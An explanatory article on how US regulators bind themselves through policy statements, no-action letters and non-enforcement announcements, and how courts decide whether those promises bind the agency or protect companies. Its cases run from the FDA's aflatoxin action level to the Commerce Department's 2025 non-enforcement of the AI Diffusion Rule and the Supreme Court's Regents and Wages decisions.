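# Regulators' Promises of Restraint and Their Effect on Enforcement Authority

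## What it means for a regulator to bind itself

A self-binding statement is a published statement in which a regulator voluntarily limits how it will use one of its powers. Regulators issue such statements in fields as different as food safety and export control. These statements raise the practical question of whether an agency that promises restraint can still do everything the law allows if it later wants to.

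In August 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, issued a statement limiting its use of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. It said it would judge conduct by its harm to competition, taking account of any business justification, and would be less likely to invoke Section 5 where other antitrust statutes were sufficient. In July 2021, under new leadership and with the statutory ban unchanged, the FTC voted three to two to rescind the statement, saying it had constrained the agency's use of its authority.

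### Where the power comes from

An American regulator has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. The statute typically declares some conduct unlawful and authorises an agency to stop it, but may leave its central terms undefined. When Congress wrote the ban on unfair methods of competition in 1914, a Senate committee considered listing the forbidden practices. It decided against this because businesses could invent new practices even if the law named twenty, according to a passage quoted in the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2021). Congress therefore left the FTC to work out what the ban covers.

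Agencies lack the money and staff to pursue every violation, so they choose which ones to pursue and what penalties to seek. This freedom is called enforcement discretion, and US courts usually do not interfere with it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts ordinarily cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A regulator that quietly drops a category of cases may therefore never have to defend that choice in court.

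An agency can announce its choice in a legislative rule or a policy statement. A legislative rule has the force of law, so the agency can bring a case against a company solely for breaking it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act, normally requires the agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect.

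A policy statement announces how an agency plans to use its discretion and does not have the force of law. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, an agency therefore cannot base an enforcement action on a breach of a policy statement, and when it applies the policy to a particular company, it has to defend the policy as though it had never issued the statement. Courts have found it hard to distinguish policy statements from binding rules. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts policy statements from notice and comment, and the FTC sought no comments on its 2015 principles. Policy statements appeal to an agency's leaders because they can issue and withdraw them quickly.

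### The forms a promise takes

Elizabeth Magill (2009), in *Agency Self-Regulation*, argued that legal scholars had spent decades urging others to limit agency discretion while overlooking how often agencies limit it themselves. She defined self-regulation as an agency limiting its own discretion when no source of authority requires it to. Statutes, court orders and executive orders count as sources of authority, so a limit that a President orders falls outside her definition, even if companies cannot tell the difference. She chose this definition partly because an agency's motives are easier to see when nobody made it act, and because scholars can compare agencies that chose differently. For example, the Justice Department and the FTC had published guidelines on how they review mergers, while the Federal Communications Commission, which rules on mergers that involve broadcast licences, had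 not.

Her category includes limits on procedure as well as substance. The Securities and Exchange Commission required a vote of the full Commission before its staff could open a formal investigation or settle on certain corporate penalties, until a new chair dropped the requirement in 2009. Self-binding statements are the published part of this practice, and they differ from one another mainly in how much the regulator gives up and to whom.

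Enforcement principles describe the cases an agency will and will not bring. The FTC's 2015 statement is one example, and the Petite policy in the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors is a firmer commitment. It generally bars a federal prosecution that follows a state or earlier federal one over substantially the same events, although the Constitution allows the federal government to prosecute after a state has done so. A penalty policy limits the penalties an agency will seek, but not which cases it will bring. Under its 2000 audit policy, the Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it, but it can still recover whatever they gained from the violation.

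Other promises apply to fewer parties or last for less time. In a no-action letter, agency staff tell one named party that they do not intend to pursue it for the conduct it has described. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent its first in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender with an automated credit model. A safe harbour is open to anyone who meets its conditions. The Food and Drug Administration once advised producers that it would not prosecute over shipments of corn with 20 parts per billion or less of contaminants such as aflatoxin, a mould toxin. A grace period restrains the agency only until a set date. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began to enforce a new limit on silica dust at building sites in September 2017, it offered employers who were making a good-faith effort 30 days of help with compliance instead of citations.

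The widest promise is an announcement that an agency will not enforce a rule at all. The US Commerce Department made one on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had issued the rule that January, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule revised the licence requirements for exports of advanced chips and added controls on model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI model. The department announced that it was rescinding the rule and directed its enforcement staff not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

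A year later the department had still not carried out the rescission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for striking them down. Its definition of a rule covers much more than legislative rules, including some policy statements.

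According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, GAO based its reasoning on the directive's breadth. The department had told its staff to stop enforcing the rule against every regulated party from then on, rather than passing over particular violations, and this in effect suspended the duties to obtain licences, report and comply. The department had also predicted a significant positive effect on the market, which GAO took as confirmation that the directive was more than an internal administrative matter. GAO accepted that there was no rescission to review yet, because the department had not gone through the rulemaking needed to repeal the rule.

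The rule remained legally in effect, but nobody enforced it. After the decision, Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation and the department had not legally excused anyone from complying.

### Why a regulator would limit itself

Agencies bind themselves largely because senior officials want their staff to decide like cases alike. Those officials cannot make every decision themselves, so field inspectors decide whether a food is adulterated and border officers decide whether a person may enter. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a study in the *Yale Law Journal*, used manuals, court filings and interviews to examine how three federal agencies supervise staff in employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration. Officials at all three believed that guidance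 has to bind frontline staff if it is to produce consistent decisions. Some courts, however, have held that guidance must leave even junior officials free to depart from it. Guidance that binds an inspector need not bind the agency head, so an agency can want strict instructions for its staff without wanting to give up any of its own discretion.

Companies want to know which conduct a regulator will leave alone, and the regulator may want them to know too, so that they can invest in it. Magill counts this kind of reliance among the things an agency may be trying to encourage. But guidance helps a company only as far as it is specific, and each specific commitment takes an option away from the agency. Maureen Ohlhausen, the only commissioner who voted against the FTC's 2015 principles, objected that they contained no examples of lawful or unlawful conduct and left businesses guessing.

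A published limit can also shield the agency from political pressure. Courts will sometimes make an agency follow its own rules, so an official whom the White House or a senator presses to make an exception can answer that the rules do not allow it. Leaders who expect to lose office can also constrain their successors by writing their policy into a legislative rule, or by setting up a procedure that needs so many signatures that change becomes slow. Magill notes that both protections are limited, since a President can appoint someone willing to change the rule and Congress can override it by statute. Publication also draws attention, sometimes from people the agency hoped to avoid, which is a reason to leave a lenient practice unwritten.

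Making a promise credible is harder. Magill draws on work about governments and investors. A state that can seize assets whenever it runs short of money will attract little investment, whatever it promises, unless someone else can hold it to the promise. An agency is in an even weaker position, because Congress, the President and the courts can each undo its decisions. But it can make changing its mind difficult. To alter a legislative rule, it has to repeat the rulemaking and give reasons that will satisfy a court. A policy statement is easier to abandon, although a court may still ask for an explanation, and the FTC needed only a vote at an open meeting to abandon one. Parties who fear a reversal should therefore consider how hard a promise would be for the agency to break, more than how reassuring it sounds.

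Magill drew on legal doctrine and political theory to describe what agencies could gain by binding themselves, and she noted that the literature contained no systematic study of enforcement guidelines. Of the possible motives, the wish to control staff has the best direct support, which comes from the later interviews. Researchers usually have to infer the other motives from the form an agency picks. For example, an agency that mainly wanted to reassure companies about the distant future would be unlikely to pick a press release.

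### Legal authority and effective authority

Legal authority is what the statute allows the regulator to do. Effective authority is what the regulator can achieve in practice, given its legal authority, its staff, its credibility and the defences available to companies.

A regulator's legal authority and its use of that authority can change separately. A policy statement cannot amend a statute, so the 2015 principles did not change the FTC's legal authority. Yet in the more than five years that followed, the FTC counted just one standalone Section 5 claim (a claim that does not depend on a breach of the other antitrust laws), apart from cases about invitations to collude. The count does not show that the statement was the reason for so few claims, because the commissioners who reported it also complained that the agency had neglected the power long before 2015.

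An agency's effective authority depends on whether it can bring a case, whether it can win, what remedy it can get, and whether it will try. Whether it can bring the case depends on the statute and on whether it has put its promise in a form that a court will enforce against it. A company may defend itself by arguing that it lacked fair notice, because US due process bars punishing people for conduct they could not have known was unlawful. It may also point to a reliance interest, a stake it acquired by acting on the agency's earlier position. Even if the agency wins, it may get only an order about future conduct, with no penalty for the past. Congress sometimes limits remedies in the statute itself. For example, a breach of the ban on unfair methods of competition carries no criminal penalty and gives private parties no right to sue. Whether the agency will try depends least on the law and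 mostly on its leadership, budget and appetite for risk.

When GAO issued its decision in May 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force, so the government could have brought a case under it. Its chances of winning were less certain because exporters could argue, as Pillsbury noted, that they had relied on the press release. A judge with some sympathy for that argument might have upheld the rule but been reluctant to impose a heavy penalty for shipments made after the announcement. The department had also said publicly that it would not enforce the rule. New leadership could quickly reverse that position, but it would still have to answer the reliance argument from exporters who had shipped chips in the meantime.

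## Whether a promise of restraint binds the agency that made it

Whether a US court will hold an agency to a promise of restraint depends mostly on how the agency made it. The usual legal argument has three premises:

1. A statement that leaves an agency's officials no discretion is a legislative rule, whatever the agency calls it.
2. A legislative rule is normally valid only if the agency first gave notice and took public comments.
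3. Agencies issue most self-binding statements without notice and comment.

If all three hold, most self-binding statements leave the agency with the power it promised not to use. They either allow officials to depart from them, and so do not bind, or remove that freedom and are invalid.

The second premise is the most secure, since it comes from the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. The act exempts, among other things, rules about an agency's own procedure and cases where the agency shows good cause to skip comments. The third premise is probably true, but nobody has counted. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations. These estimates cover much more than promises of restraint, because guidance includes policy statements of all kinds and documents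 that explain how an agency reads the law. Agencies also sometimes invite comments on draft guidance voluntarily. Judges have disagreed mainly about the first premise.

### The FDA's promise about corn

Federal law treats food as adulterated if it contains certain added poisons, but some contamination is unavoidable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sets action levels to tell producers how much of a contaminant it will tolerate. It set the level for aflatoxins at 20 parts per billion in 1969, partly because its testing methods were limited, according to FDA's *Action Levels for Aflatoxins in Animal Feeds*. A government lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1986 that action levels were informal, internal guidelines for prosecutors. The justices described them as closer to a promise, an assurance to producers that FDA ordinarily would not enforce the adulteration provisions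 against them.

The Community Nutrition Institute and others sued, arguing that FDA's action level for corn was a legislative rule issued without notice and comment. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many of the challenges to agency action, agreed by two votes to one. It applied the binding-norm test, which asks whether a statement imposes rights or obligations now and whether it genuinely leaves officials free to exercise discretion. Judges give some weight to the agency's label for the statement but much more to the statement's wording, and in earlier cases the court had treated the choice between "will" and "may" as decisive.

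FDA's regulations said an action level defined the point at which food "will be deemed to be adulterated". They also allowed FDA to grant exemptions, which producers would hardly need if the levels were not binding. FDA had also announced in a formal notice that producers could not ship food with more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin across state lines.

FDA replied, reasonably, that if it took a producer to court, it would have to prove that the corn was adulterated under the statute, and a reading above 20 parts per billion would not by itself prove this. The majority accepted that this point favoured the agency, because it meant the level did not fully bind producers. But the majority was convinced that FDA had bound itself. FDA had conceded at oral argument that it would be "daunting indeed" to persuade a court that it could properly prosecute a producer whose corn was under the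 level. The majority therefore held that the action level was a legislative rule, and that it was invalid because FDA had never taken comments on it.

Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point and would have asked only whether the statement had the force of law in later proceedings. Under his test, the action level would have been a policy statement, because FDA would still have had to prove adulteration. If Starr was right, the first premise fails, and an agency can commit itself firmly without making a legislative rule. The D.C. Circuit has stayed with the majority's view. In 2002 it struck down Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on toxic clean-ups, partly because the document appeared to commit the agency to accepting applications that used a particular toxicity value.

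In the corn case, the court held that FDA could not publish a firm threshold for overlooking contaminated corn without taking comments first, but it treated leniency towards particular shipments differently. FDA had sometimes let producers blend contaminated corn with clean corn until the mixture fell below the limit, and it conceded that the blended feed was adulterated. All three judges held that they could not review FDA's choice to allow blending, because the statute leaves it to FDA to decide when to enforce.

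In 1990 FDA turned its action levels into non-binding guidelines and created a separate category of binding "regulatory limits", which it would set through notice and comment, according to Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*. The wording of the action levels changed less than their legal status. The majority in *Young* had cited a 1980 booklet in which FDA wrote that it "will take legal action" at or above an action level, and FDA's *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances* (2000) repeated that sentence almost word for word.

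### Wording and practice

A year before the corn decision, the same court had refused to hold an agency to its guidelines. In September 1980 a federal inspector found a landing in a Colorado mine shaft, 75 feet above the bottom, with only a chain across it where the rules required a substantial safety gate. The Labor Department cited both the contractor building the shaft and Occidental, the mine's operator, which faced a proposed fine of $90. Occidental objected that the department had not followed its own published guidelines, which listed four situations in which it would ordinarily cite a mine operator for a contractor's violation. The independent commission that reviews mine safety cases dismissed the citation against Occidental.

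In *Brock v. Cathedral Bluffs Shale Oil Co* (1986), the D.C. Circuit reversed the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on that court, wrote that the department had left itself room to depart from its guidelines with phrases such as "ordinarily" and "as a general rule". It had also kept the guidelines out of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of rules with legal effect. Scalia added that judges should hesitate to find a commitment not to enforce unless the agency had clearly made one. In *Cathedral Bluffs Shale Oil* (1986), the commission then sent the case back to an administrative judge to decide whether Occidental was liable.

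Occidental tried to hold the Labor Department to a promise of restraint, but the department won. The Community Nutrition Institute succeeded in its challenge to a similar promise by FDA. Both decisions left the agency free of the limit it had set for itself.

Cautious wording does not always keep a policy statement from being treated as binding. In 1991 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced case-by-case fines with a schedule. The base fine for a false distress call, for example, was 80% of the statutory maximum, or $20,000 for a broadcaster and $80,000 for a telephone company. Officials could then adjust the fine for factors such as good faith. The FCC called the schedule a policy statement and said 12 times that it could depart from it, but a trade group of telephone companies still challenged it.

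In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the D.C. Circuit could check the FCC's record. The court noted that the FCC had used the schedule in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. The court discounted seven of these. In three, the FCC had decided not to pursue the violation at all. In another, it had applied a separate policy for ships whose inspection certificates expired at sea. In three more, it had kept the base fine and left out an increase. In the eighth, it had imposed a fine of $1,000 where the schedule started at $8,000, but its explanation was ambiguous.

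The FCC had also made the schedule difficult to contest. When the trade group objected to it, the commission replied that such objections belonged in specific cases. When a party to a specific case argued that its fine was unfair, an FCC bureau replied that the party should have objected to the schedule. The court set the schedule aside. The FCC's general counsel said afterwards that the agency would not consider rebates for licensees who had already paid, according to the Reporters Committee's *Appeals court strikes down FCC guidelines fining broadcasters*.

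Courts rarely rely on evidence that officials apply a policy statement rigidly. Parrillo found only one appellate decision that clearly rested on such evidence alone, a 2015 immigration case, and he considered the FCC case arguably a second. Judges find it hard to determine how officials behave from day to day, so they usually focus on the text. An agency that avoids mandatory language has a good chance of defending its policy statement, even if its staff follow it rigidly.

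Withdrawing a promise can also create problems for an agency. In 1984 FDA announced that nuclear pharmacies did not have to register as drug establishments if they made radioactive drugs to fill prescriptions. In 1995 it reversed this position for drugs used in positron emission tomography, a type of medical scan, and said that their makers would have to register and meet its approval and manufacturing requirements. FDA made this change without notice and comment. It argued that it had only deferred those requirements and was now reversing a discretionary decision.

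In *Syncor International Corporation v. Shalala* (1997), the D.C. Circuit confirmed that an agency may change a true policy statement, even abruptly, because the statement describes how the agency will enforce a legal duty and does not alter the duty. But the court held that the 1995 notice was new regulation and ordered the lower court to vacate it. FDA had by then stopped defending the notice as a policy statement and called it an interpretation of the statute, so the judges did not have to decide whether a policy statement could have had the same effect, though they doubted it. *Syncor* complicates the original dilemma because it suggests that an agency may need notice and comment to start regulating businesses it had earlier left alone, even if its earlier restraint was never binding.

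### When an agency must follow its own rules

An agency has to obey its own regulations, a principle that takes its name from *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi was facing deportation and had asked for relief. The Justice Department's regulations left the decision to an appeals board, which had to use its own judgment. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of people he wanted deported, with Accardi's name on it. The Supreme Court held that, while the regulations remained in force, the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision.

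The Court applied the same idea to a promise of restraint in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The Attorney General had issued a regulation giving the Watergate special prosecutor the power to contest claims of executive privilege. The Attorney General could have revoked the regulation but had not, so it bound the executive branch, and the special prosecutor could pursue President Nixon's tapes.

The principle has much less force for guidance. In *Cathedral Bluffs*, Scalia called it axiomatic that agencies must follow their regulations but need not follow general statements of policy. The Supreme Court has not always drawn so clear a line. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), it refused to let the Bureau of Indian Affairs deny benefits under an eligibility rule that the bureau had left unpublished in violation of its own manual. Five years later, in *United States v. Caceres*, it let prosecutors use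 recordings that tax agents had made without the approvals their manual required, reasoning that neither the Constitution nor a statute required those approvals. A company that relies on an enforcement manual is therefore in a weak position unless it can point to a source of law beyond the manual.

An agency can validly bind itself by putting its promise in mandatory language in a legislative rule adopted through notice and comment. Under the *Accardi* principle, the agency then cannot bring cases that the rule excludes, even if the statute would allow them. But the rule cannot excuse the agency from enforcement that Congress has made compulsory.

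The Labor Department first proposed a rule under which certain contractors would generally have sole responsibility for their violations at mines. It abandoned the proposal largely because of the comments it received, and instead issued the guidelines considered in *Cathedral Bluffs*. Rulemaking is the valid way to make a binding promise, but it gives opponents a chance to stop the promise, which is one reason an agency might prefer a policy statement.

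An agency cannot make its rule permanent, but the Administrative Procedure Act treats amending or repealing a rule as rulemaking. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies must use the same procedure to change a rule as they used to issue it. The Court also held that agencies could change their interpretations of regulations without taking comments, ending a contrary doctrine that the D.C. Circuit had repeated in *Syncor*. If people have relied on a rule, the agency may have to explain its repeal more fully. Until the repeal takes effect, the old limit still binds the agency, even under new leaders who dislike it.

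### Challenges to restraint itself

*Heckler v. Chaney* makes it difficult for people who want more enforcement to argue that an agency's restraint is itself unlawful. Prisoners on death row had asked FDA to investigate the drugs that states used for lethal injections. The FDA commissioner refused because he doubted that he had jurisdiction and did not think an investigation was a good use of resources when the public faced no serious danger. An appeals court sided with the prisoners, partly because FDA had described itself in a policy statement as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that use of the policy statement and ruled for the agency.

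*Three-Branch Monte* (Bhagwat, 1996) explains why the Court presumed that judges could not review an agency's decision not to act. In making that decision, the agency has to weigh competing demands on its resources, which courts are badly placed to second-guess. It is also not using coercive power against anyone, and its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. The Court allowed challengers to rebut the presumption where Congress had set guidelines for enforcement, but left open whether an agency's own regulations could supply such guidelines. It also left open cases in which an agency refuses to act only because it thinks it lacks jurisdiction, or adopts a policy so extreme that it abdicates its statutory responsibilities.

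The Court cited *Adams v. Richardson* (1973) as an example of abdication. In that case, the D.C. Circuit had ordered federal officials to begin enforcement against segregated state college systems that they continued to fund. The abdication exception could matter when an agency announces that it will not enforce a rule at all, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule. But the Court has never specified how much non-enforcement amounts to abdication, and an agency that still pursues some violations can easily argue that it has not abdicated.

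Bhagwat thinks the *Chaney* presumption encourages agencies to make policy without judicial scrutiny. An agency that writes rules, prosecutes and decides cases can change what the law means in practice by not pursuing some violations, and under *Chaney* it may never have to justify the pattern. He would require agencies to state, defend and follow consistent enforcement policies, but would leave them considerable freedom over the content. The D.C. Circuit at first extended *Chaney* to announcements of general enforcement policy, but courts narrowed it in the decade after the decision. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit relied on *Chaney* again when it declined to review the EPA's agreements not to sue livestock farms over air pollution.

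The Supreme Court added another obstacle in *United States v. Texas* (2023). In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security had issued guidelines that prioritized arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered the country unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana argued that immigration statutes required more arrests and that the states bore costs when the department did not make them. Eight justices ruled against the states. Five of them, in an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, held that the states lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because a party ordinarily cannot sue to make the government arrest or prosecute someone else.

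Kavanaugh left open a different result if the executive wholly abandoned its responsibilities or if a policy also granted legal benefits. The 2015 immigration case involved such benefits. An appeals court blocked a programme that offered some immigrants protection from deportation and access to work permits, and the Supreme Court's four-to-four split in 2016 left that ruling in place.

The Community Nutrition Institute might still have standing today, because its complaint concerned food safety and a missing procedure rather than the failure to prosecute a particular producer. But few people can challenge a promise of restraint, since the companies that benefit from it have no reason to sue and many of those who object to it cannot. A promise that would fail the binding-norm test may therefore stay in use for years. FDA had applied its 20 parts per billion level for 18 years before the D.C.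 Circuit struck it down.

### Why officials keep promises that do not bind them

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied whether officials treat guidance as flexibly as the law requires. Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes, across eight areas of regulation. About a quarter were career officials, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from unions and advocacy groups. Of the 100 people outside government, 58 had once worked for a federal agency. He found interviewees by asking well-connected people for names and then asking the people they named for more. The method suits a subject with few written records, but it cannot show how often officials depart from guidance across the government.

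Parrillo's interviewees reported that companies often had no practical choice but to follow guidance and that agencies were sometimes inflexible about it, though neither problem was universal. Robert Anthony had argued in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, Guidances, Manuals, and the Like* (1992), the most influential academic work on the subject, that agencies often set out to coerce companies through documents they claimed were not binding. Parrillo found instead that officials usually had more ordinary motives.

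Industry pressed the EPA for equal treatment. Eric Schaeffer, a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA, said that companies negotiating a settlement would ask whether the agency was going to require the same of everyone else. Adam Kushner, who later held the same post, said that companies would accept even a penalty policy they considered arbitrary if the agency applied it to all of them. Officials also worried that one exception would prompt many requests for others, and that Congress or advocacy groups would suspect favouritism.

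In principle, an agency can meet these concerns by explaining each exception and treating similar cases alike. But staff need time to evaluate each request, get senior approval and record the decision. Some officials had helped write the guidance and felt attached to it, and others did not find the legal distinction between guidance and rules intuitive.

Promises of restraint raise another problem because the companies they benefit have no reason to challenge them. A company facing strict guidance can ask for an exception, which forces officials to think again. Advocacy groups could object to lenient guidance, but they are often absent from individual inspections and settlements because they may lack the money to take part or may not know that a case exists. When they are absent, nobody asks officials to use the discretion they have formally kept. After *Community Nutrition*, agencies often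 added stronger disclaimers to their guidance instead of taking public comments, so the decision did less than it might have for the people it was meant to protect.

Companies can often rely on these promises in practice, even when no court would enforce them. Parrillo cites Donna Nagy's 1998 finding that the Securities and Exchange Commission appeared never to have proceeded against anyone who relied in good faith on a no-action letter from its staff. A former senior lawyer at the Department of Transportation could not recall an enforcement case in which the department went back on guidance from its headquarters. A lawyer at a large company personally estimated the protection from EPA guidance at 98%. Parrillo's evidence on lenient guidance is thinner than his evidence on guidance that makes demands, and some of it comes from other scholars, but the accounts are consistent.

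### The 2025 memo on digital assets

More recently, on 7 April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*, a Justice Department memo about cryptocurrency and other digital assets. He told prosecutors to stop targeting exchanges and mixing services for what their users did or for unwitting violations of regulations. He also told them not to charge certain licensing and registration offences unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. The memo included a standard disclaimer that it created no rights enforceable in court.

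Federal prosecutors in Manhattan were then preparing to try Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, a mixing service that pools cryptocurrency from many users, which makes it harder to trace. In 2023 a grand jury had charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The last charge rested on two theories: that the business had failed to register with the federal government, and that it had moved money Storm knew came from crime.

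In May 2025 the prosecutors told the judge that they and Blanche's office had reviewed the case and considered it consistent with the memo. They dropped only the registration theory. In August a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and failed to agree on the other two.

The memo narrowed the case against Storm even though he had no right to enforce it. But the department decided for itself what the promise covered, and its reading allowed it to keep prosecuting Storm, who had developed a mixing service. If Storm had asked the court to hold prosecutors to a broader reading, both the disclaimer and the reasoning in *Cathedral Bluffs* would have counted against him.

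## What a withdrawn promise still protects

A promise that a company cannot enforce in court may still give the company a defence after the agency withdraws it. The company can argue that the agency had given it no reason to think its conduct was unlawful, or that the agency changed its position without considering those who had relied on the old one. Neither argument requires the company to show that the promise bound the agency under the binding-norm test. Both have worked in court, but they mostly protect what a company did before the withdrawal.

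### Fair notice

Due process requires a law to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to an agency that had changed its policy. Federal law bans indecent broadcasts, and the FCC enforces the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. In 2001, the FCC announced in a policy statement that a fleeting sexual reference tended to weigh against finding a violation.

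In 2002 and 2003, Fox broadcast two awards shows in which the singer Cher and a presenter, Nicole Richie, swore in unscripted remarks. ABC showed a woman's nude buttocks for about seven seconds in the police drama *NYPD Blue*. In a 2004 case about another network, the FCC decided that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied its new approach to the earlier Fox and ABC broadcasts.

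The FCC fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, or nearly $1.24 million in total. The government argued that ABC had been on notice since 1960, when the FCC declared that televising nudes "might well raise a serious question" under the statute. The Court found that remark too isolated and ambiguous to support such a large fine. More recently, the FCC had described 30 seconds of nude buttocks in another programme as "very brief" and found no violation.

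Fox had received no fine, and the FCC said it would not hold the broadcasts against the company in any other context. The government called this a "policy of forbearance" and argued that it left Fox with no constitutional complaint. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute allowed the FCC to consider past offences when setting later fines, and an official finding of indecency could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. The agency could not make up for the missing notice by promising restraint. The Court set aside the findings against both networks but left the FCC free to keep or revise its stricter policy for future broadcasts.

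The Court was especially concerned about notice because the rules affected free speech, but it said so abrupt a change would be a problem on any subject. The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result in a mortgage case, *PHH Corp. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act bans kickbacks for referring customers. PHH, a mortgage lender, referred borrowers to insurers that then bought reinsurance from a PHH affiliate. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which then enforced the act, had addressed such arrangements in letters in 1997 and 2004, according to Financial Services Perspectives' *D.C. Circuit Court Finds the CFPB Misinterpreted Section 8 of RESPA* (2016). The department considered them lawful if the insurers paid no more than the reinsurance was worth.

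The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later took over enforcement and adopted a stricter reading. Its director, Richard Cordray, dismissed the earlier guidance as "not binding" and the industry's reliance on it as "not particularly germane", according to Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog. He ordered PHH to pay $109 million.

In 2016 a panel of the D.C. Circuit held that Cordray had misread the act. It also held that, even if his new reading was correct, he could not apply it to conduct that the earlier guidance had permitted. The full court reinstated both holdings in January 2018 but rejected the panel's conclusion that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. JD Supra's *PHH v. CFPB Beyond the Headlines* argues that readers easily overlooked the second holding, on fair notice, amid the dispute over the bureau's structure. That holding had practical value for lenders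 because, as Orrick's *Is the CFPB Bound By Its NonBinding Guidance* (2018) points out, most mortgages last 30 years and companies cannot redesign financial products whenever an agency's leadership changes.

In both cases the agency had indicated that the conduct was lawful. Many promises of restraint are narrower. The agency says that the conduct is unlawful but that it intends to spend its resources elsewhere. A company that reads such a promise knows what the law forbids, so it will have a harder time claiming that it lacked fair notice. It can still ask for a smaller penalty on the ground that it acted openly and in good faith.

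### The duty to explain a change

The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In its first decision on the Fox broadcasts, in 2009, the Supreme Court said that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. Ballotpedia's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* reproduces a passage in which the Court added that an agency must explain more when the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or when the old policy created serious reliance interests.

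The FCC passed this test because it had acknowledged the change and the Court accepted its view that even one expletive could harm a child. But an agency with good reasons for a new policy may still be unable to punish companies for earlier conduct. Three years later, the FCC lost over the same Fox broadcasts because they had aired before the new policy existed.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court considered DACA, a programme of restraint. A 2012 memo had allowed people who came to the United States unlawfully as children to apply for temporary protection from deportation and permission to work. About 700,000 people were taking part when the department announced in 2017 that it would end the programme. The government argued that participants had no valid reliance interests because the memo said it conferred no substantive rights.

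The Court held, by five votes to four, that the disclaimer did not settle the question. Participants had enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes. The department could have decided that other concerns mattered more, but only after considering these interests, which it had not done. It had also failed to consider ending the work permits while keeping the protection from deportation. The Court sent the matter back to the department, which remained free to end the programme with a better explanation.

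Companies fared worse in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). In 2016, FDA declared that e-cigarettes needed its authorisation, which made most e-cigarettes on the market illegal. It delayed enforcement for two to three years so that manufacturers could apply, and it published guidance on what their applications should contain. It then rejected applications from two companies that made flavoured liquids for refillable devices. The companies argued that FDA had changed its requirements after telling them what it wanted.

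Part of the companies' argument concerned FDA's enforcement priorities. In 2020 FDA had said it would concentrate on flavoured products sold in cartridges, and the companies sold theirs in bottles. A unanimous Court found no change of position, because FDA had also listed products likely to appeal to minors among its priorities and had never offered a safe harbour for all products sold without cartridges. Even if FDA had changed its position, it had a good reason, because surveys showed that young people were moving from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposable devices.

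The Court also held that a belief about how an agency is likely to use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. It contrasted the companies' position with that of the car dealers in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), who had relied for decades on the Labor Department's view that certain employees were exempt from overtime pay.

FDA did go back on one assurance. It had called marketing plans "critical" to its review, but it decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate the ones these companies submitted. FDA did not contest the lower court's finding that this was an error, but argued that the error was harmless because it had reviewed similar plans from other manufacturers and still rejected them. The justices sent the question of whether the error was harmless back to the appeals court. A company may therefore prove that an agency went back on its word and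 still lose, if the agency would have reached the same decision anyway.

The decision left open whether an agency must explain a change from non-binding guidance. The Supreme Court noted that it had traditionally applied the duty to explain a change to positions that agencies had taken in more formal settings. *Regents* involved a policy statement, but that statement set up a standard review process resembling adjudication. Neither side in *Wages* disputed that the duty also covered non-binding guidance, so the Court assumed this without deciding it. In a later case, the government could argue that an agency owes no explanation for abandoning an ordinary policy statement. The Court also declined to decide whether FDA had denied the companies due process by failing to give clear notice.

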